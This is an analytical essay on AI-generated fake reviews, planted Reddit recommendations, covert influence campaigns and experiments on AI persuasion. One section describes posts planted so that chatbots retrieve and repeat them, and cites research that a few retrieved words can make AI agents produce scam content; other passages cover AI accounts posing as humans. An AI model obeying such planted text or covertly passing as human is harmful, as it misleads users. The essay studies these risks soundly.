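The best attempt to find an effect on real ratings is *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), which analyzes 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using detectors. It compares the seven days before and the seven days after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. Its difference-in-differences design treats verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, as the unaffected group.

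After these dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The change was largest three to five days after the event and then faded. It was driven by new models rather than price cuts. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI more to attack competitors than to praise themselves, though they note that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism.

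The effect is tiny for any one company. If an extra star raises demand by 38%, as in the shopping experiment, a change of 0.017 stars shifts demand by about 0.6%. Five or six extra one-star reviews per 1,000 unverified reviews would be enough to change the rating by that much, which would explain why the total number of reviews didn't detectably rise.

It is much less clear that AI was the cause. The estimate draws on millions of reviews but only ten events, and the published margins of error allow for differences between companies, not between dates. One of the dates is 18 December 2024, so the "after" week ends on Christmas Day. People whose presents hadn't arrived may have complained directly on Trustpilot, which would affect unverified reviews more than the verified ones that companies often invite. Two of the events involved only models for live conversation, which would be an odd choice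 for writing reviews.

Lerman and colleagues also expected AI reviews to be more alike, but found no significant change in similarity. Even if AI caused the rise in one-star reviews, angry customers may have used it to write real complaints. Lerman and colleagues couldn't separate those complaints from reviews by invented customers, and only the latter would be misleading.

### Accusations in book reviews

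Some reviewers also complain that they suspect AI made the product. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, as alleging that AI had written the book. Two of those contained no such allegation, which leaves 36, or 4.2%.

The allegations were concentrated in reviews of books about generative AI, where they appeared in 13 of 37 critical reviews (35.1%). All 13 were for three titles. Gardening books had the next highest share, at 5.7%. These percentages describe the most prominent criticism, since Dibia used Amazon's "most helpful" order and collected extra one-star reviews. The share among all reviews would be much lower.

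Of the 36 reviewers who made the allegation, 8 relied mainly on writing style, such as dashes and sentences in three parts. Another 7 pointed to shallow content, and 7 gave no evidence. Only 7 relied mainly on more concrete evidence, either visible AI output in the book or an author who didn't seem to exist. One reader of a colouring book noticed a figure with leaves growing out of its head.

At least two of the accusations were false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some readers now seem to use "AI-generated" to mean "formulaic". Repeated accusations against one title are better evidence if they cite separate facts, but they may also reflect a shared prejudice that dashes are a sign of AI writing.

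Allegations of AI authorship had no visible effect on ratings or sales rank. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings and reviews, although half of its sampled critical reviews made that allegation. Books with at least one allegation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This null result is weak because every book in the sample was a current bestseller. A book that lost its readers because of such accusations would have dropped off the list before Dibia could sample it. A better test would follow new books from publication and compare sales before and after the first accusation with sales of similar books that hadn't been accused.

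### Posts written for chatbots to repeat

People who distrust shop reviews often add "reddit" to a search, hoping to find someone with nothing to sell. Reddit is also among the sources chatbots cite most often, and OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use its content, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

Companies such as the peptide sellers that targeted r/Biohackers have responded with "answer engine optimisation", which means trying to get a product into chatbots' answers. When someone asks a chatbot about a product, it retrieves the thread with the planted post and includes the recommendation in its answer. The user may never see the posting account's history or the replies from people who disagreed. Very little text may be enough, as Koebler has also reported on research in which 13 words retrieved from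 a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scam content.

A planted comment can also harm people who never read the thread, if a chatbot draws on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 people read a thread and a planted comment persuades 2% of them, or 60 people. If a chatbot draws on the thread in 50,000 answers and this leads 0.5% of those users to buy the product, the comment has persuaded another 250 people, none of whom appear in the forum's records. An experiment that randomly removed planted comments for some of the forum's readers would miss all 250. Users who check with two chatbots may also think they have two independent recommendations when both came from the same thread.

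Reddit says it is fighting this marketing with its own AI, and it relies heavily on users to remove posts that break the rules. Its checks that a human runs a suspicious account can't stop real people from taking money for a recommendation. The r/Biohackers ban covers new posts, so chatbots may still find older ones. There is no public estimate of how much planted content any of these measures stops.

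Buying a recommendation is cheap. In September 2026, a service called REDCmts charged $9.99 for one Reddit comment and $699.99 for a hundred, from what it called "real, aged accounts". Vijeh quotes these prices in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* and then looks for signs of astroturfing in 51,129 comments from six forums about knives.

Vijeh scored 987 regular commenters by how often they named brands, giving more weight to those who kept naming the same one. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone asked what to buy. Randomly reassigning the authors' names among the mentions gave an average share of 7.9%. For one brand, these accounts wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%.

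That is evidence of concentration, but it doesn't establish that anyone was paid. Someone who loves a particular Japanese knife maker will also recommend it in every thread for free. The full histories of the most brand-heavy accounts looked ordinary, with a typical age of 4.5 years and activity in 66 forums, much like a comparison group. This doesn't rule out planted recommendations, since sellers advertise old accounts because they look ordinary. If a study checks many brands, one is likely to stand out by chance.

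Better evidence would come from payment records, or from a vendor's list of the comments it had delivered. Researchers could measure the effect on chatbots without knowing who paid. They could ask a chatbot the same shopping questions many times, with and without a suspect thread among the pages it retrieves, and count how often it recommends the product the thread promotes. To estimate the harm in dollars, they could multiply the difference between the two rates by the number of people who ask such questions, the share who follow the advice, and the average loss from a bad purchase.

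## Evidence that covert online influence has small effects

Anyone can buy a hundred Reddit comments for $699.99, but readers may ignore them. Many researchers think that covert campaigns mostly fail to change people's minds, and that AI will not make them much more effective. Their best-known evidence predates ChatGPT and concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), whose accounts posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election.

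### The Russian campaign on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts that reached their feeds. Participants gave their opinions in April 2016 and again just before the election, then reported afterwards how they had voted. The researchers could see which posts reached each feed, but not which ones people read.

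About 63% of users had at least one IRA post in their feed, but the top 1% of users received 70% of the posts and the top 10% received 98%. The top 1% of this sample is about 15 people. By a rough calculation from the published totals, they averaged more than 30,000 IRA posts each over eight months, while the bottom 90% averaged about ten. Strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, users received an average of 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

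Users with more IRA posts in their feeds did not detectably change their views on eight political issues, their ideology or their sense of how far apart the candidates were. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, equivalence tests ruled out associations larger than 0.2 SD. This limit is loose, since 0.2 SD is 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no opinion that half of people hold.

The limit on changes in votes is tighter. The estimated effect was a net shift of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.78 points would have changed the margin among Twitter users by 1.56 points. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, which reduces the change across the electorate to roughly 0.33 points. Clinton would have needed to win Wisconsin, among other states, and Trump's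 margin there was 0.77 points. The IRA's Twitter campaign alone is therefore unlikely to have decided the election.

This conclusion assumes that the comparison is fair, but users were not randomly assigned to receive the posts. The people who received most of them also could not have shifted much further towards Trump. As Eady and colleagues acknowledge, the result could have been different if the same posts had reached other users.

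Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. They compared people who first interacted with an Internet Research Agency (IRA) account between the two surveys with people who hadn't interacted with one. Interactions included liking an IRA post, following an IRA account or having a friend who mentioned one. These interactions had no significant association with any of six outcomes, including political ideology and feelings towards the other party.

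The group that interacted with IRA accounts had 44 people, compared with 1,106 in the other group. By a rough calculation, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 0.43 SD or larger, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 67th. A longer comparison covered 2016 to 2018 and looked only at ideology. It included 213 people who had interacted with IRA accounts and could reliably detect effects of about 0.21 SD or larger. Interactions with IRA accounts made up 0.1% of these users' likes, mentions and retweets on average, so an effect of either size would have been very surprising.

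Some evidence suggests larger effects. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they posted, and in what tone, after IRA bots contacted them. The working paper describes these changes as correlational, and someone who posts more often hasn't necessarily changed their mind.

### Why sceptics expect AI to change little

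Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that limited attention restricts the influence of misinformation much more than limited supply does. The internet already holds more falsehoods than anyone could read, so using AI to write another million adds little to what people see. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, a propaganda site used AI to publish more articles on more topics, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. But the site benefits only if more people read its articles, and the experiment can't show whether they do because it recruited its own readers.

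The argument about attention works better for articles than for replies. People don't have to go looking for a reply to their own post, and replies can be scarce. In the Thanksgiving experiment, 63% of the students who posted in threads without AI got no reply. An AI that replies to such people has little competition for their attention. In a thread with hundreds of comments, however, one more comment competes with all the others, and the sceptics are probably right.

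Another argument is that harmful content mostly reaches people who already agree with it. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate overstates how much harmful content the average person sees, how far algorithms are to blame for that exposure, and how much social media contributes to wider problems such as polarization. The Russian campaign fits their view of exposure, since people mostly received IRA posts through retweets by accounts they followed, and people tend to follow accounts they agree with.

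An undisclosed machine participant can reach undecided people without retweets by commenting where they are already talking, as the accounts on r/ChangeMyView did when they replied to people who had asked for counterarguments. Nobody seems to have measured whether the audience for such accounts is as one-sided as the IRA's was.

Sceptics also doubt that better or more personal messages would help much. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their view that polished text may look less authentic, and that personalised messages do little because most recipients aren't paying attention. Later evidence supports the point about personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a model's effect increased by only 0.43 points on a 100-point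 scale of agreement when it had information about the person it was talking to.

Readers may also discount what anonymous strangers tell them, as Bail and colleagues suggest. If they discount machines even more, a machine should be more persuasive when it pretends to be human. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this with 5,198 people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. It was just as persuasive when it claimed to be human as when it identified itself as AI. The 95% interval rules out an immediate gain from claiming to be human of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. This suggests that a chatbot adds little to its persuasiveness by hiding that it is AI. But the chatbot changed opinions in both conditions, so people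 evidently don't completely discount what strangers tell them, even when the stranger is an AI.

The sceptics' evidence from outside the laboratory includes the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects some people had predicted for generative AI did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is evidence against forecasts of a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence against an effect of half a percentage point, which nobody would notice in most election results. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

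Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale, because most people will go on reading little political news. But they think AI will help groups with few resources produce content and monitor people. On this view, the number of covert campaigns could grow even if each one persuades hardly anyone.

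### Campaigns that AI companies stopped

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes four cases of covert influence, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The reach of such campaigns seems to vary widely. Posts from the single batch that OpenAI described drew from almost no views to tens of thousands. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a sign that AI does not reliably find covert campaigns an audience.

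However, the campaigns that companies catch are a biased sample. A company can find only those that use its own models, and it is more likely to find careless ones. Operators who download a model and run it on their own computers leave nothing in the company's logs. Blocking a campaign early also keeps its reach low. All of this makes covert campaigns look less effective than they are. Anthropic's choice of cases may have the opposite effect, since it picks the most "notable and novel" ones and warns that they aren't typical.

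Estimates of reach based on detected campaigns can be much too low if skilled campaigns are harder to detect. Suppose 90 crude campaigns reach 1,000 people each and 10 skilled ones reach 500,000 each. If investigators catch 60% of the crude campaigns and 10% of the skilled ones, the campaigns they catch reach about 10,000 people on average, while the average for all 100 is about 51,000.

Something similar happened in the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView. The 13 accounts that escaped Reddit's early shadow bans must have earned nearly all of the experiment's deltas. Anyone who studied only the accounts that Reddit caught early would have concluded that the experiment reached almost no one.

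### How much AI can persuade people who pay attention

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which a model argues with one person at a time. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. In the average condition, the conversation moved their agreement by 9.4 points out of 100.

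A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model. The published differences imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The message figure is more useful for forums than the conversation figure, because the accounts on r/ChangeMyView argued almost entirely through single comments of about the same length.

People may also have learned something from the models, since 81% of the factual claims were rated as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate. The most persuasive combination of features had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims made with it were inaccurate. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but packing more claims into a conversation did make models more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product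 of making more claims.

Earlier work, including a study by Salvi and colleagues (2025), had suggested that some chatbots could match or beat ordinary online workers at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against stronger opponents, including world champion debaters competing for cash bonuses. The researchers didn't tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was human or AI, so the AI was an undisclosed participant in a private chat.

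| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. In a live chat, an operator who wants an AI to pass for a person may therefore have to make it less persuasive.

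That trade-off may be smaller on a forum, where long comments are common and nobody expects a reply within a minute. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered.

Most of the persuasive effect eventually disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) in a follow-up survey five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

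If the AI's effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. Still, it suggests that most of the change in opinion fades quickly, while a small part lasts much longer.

Effects on behaviour may not last even that long. In another of the 2026 experiments, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. When the same people decided about a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

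### When people can scroll past

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for money, but outside a study, a message has to get someone's attention before it can change their mind. Chen and colleagues estimated how hard this is by advertising conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages.

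In their survey experiment, the chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. If the chatbot had the same effect on the people who answered the advertisement, the lasting effect would average only 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advertisement.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. AI's apparent advantage depends on their assumption that chatbots would be as effective in the real world as in the survey, while advertisements would have only 1% of their survey effect. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for advertisements, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter.

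Undisclosed machine participants avoid part of this problem because they join discussions that people are already reading. But many readers will skim or skip their comments. If 1% of a forum's million readers give a machine's comment as much attention as a paid study participant would, and 5% of those readers change their minds for at least a month, the comment has persuaded 500 people. The average effect across the forum is then 0.05 percentage points, which is far too small for any feasible experiment to detect.

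Readers who do pay attention may also be harder for AI to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and those people are presumably less likely to read a long thread about it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert arguments had less than a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

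### Average effects, total effects and future models

"Small effects" can mean that the average effect per person is small, that the total effect is small, or that effects will stay small as models improve. There is fairly good evidence that the average effect is small. The two Twitter studies rule out only large effects, but Velez and colleagues' experiment and the low response to Chen and colleagues' advertisement suggest that effects shrink when people aren't paying close attention.

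This evidence concerns people's own opinions and votes. The Twitter studies didn't measure whether people trusted other users less or misjudged how many others agreed with them, and a campaign could cause either harm without changing anyone's mind.

The total effect is much less certain. Eady and colleagues estimate that about 51 million Americans used Twitter in 2016. If their interval for votes is applied to all of these users, the net shift could be anywhere from about 400,000 people towards Trump to 590,000 towards Clinton. A campaign could also do harm with a net effect of zero. If it misled 10,000 people in each direction, the election result would not change, but 20,000 people would have worse beliefs.

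Data from 2016 and 2017 can't show whether effects will stay small as models improve. In more relevant experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that models become about 1.6 points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Models may therefore become more persuasive even if they stop getting larger.

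But attention may matter more than persuasive skill. Going from the average condition in those experiments to the most persuasive combination would multiply the effect by 1.7, whereas raising the share of readers who pay attention from 1% to 5% would multiply it by five. The sceptics' forecast therefore depends mainly on whether machines get better at holding people's attention.

A machine could spend months becoming a familiar member of a forum. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective. No experiment seems to have tested an undisclosed machine participant that forum members had come to know in this way.

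### The cost of alarm

Warnings about covert influence may also do some harm. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". People who believed trolls had decided the 2016 election may have been more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This is conjecture, because the study didn't measure trust in elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, also argue that one-sided discussion of AI's effect on elections has costs.

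In the last month of the 2016 campaign, users received about 25 times as many posts from national news media as from Russia's Internet Research Agency, so a news story about bots could reach far more people than the bots themselves. But the sceptics' reasoning about attention also suggests that a single alarming story has little effect, because readers skim it and forget it. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's quiz about AI images lowered trust in news by only 0.1 SD, and even that effect may not have lasted.

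The harm caused by alarm about bots may also depend on how journalists report the problem. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning readers to a story saying only that bots have infiltrated a forum, or to one that adds an estimate of how few replies the bots write. Both groups would then rate posts by people whose identities the researchers had verified. If the estimate kept trust in those people from falling, journalists could warn readers about bots with little harm to honest members.
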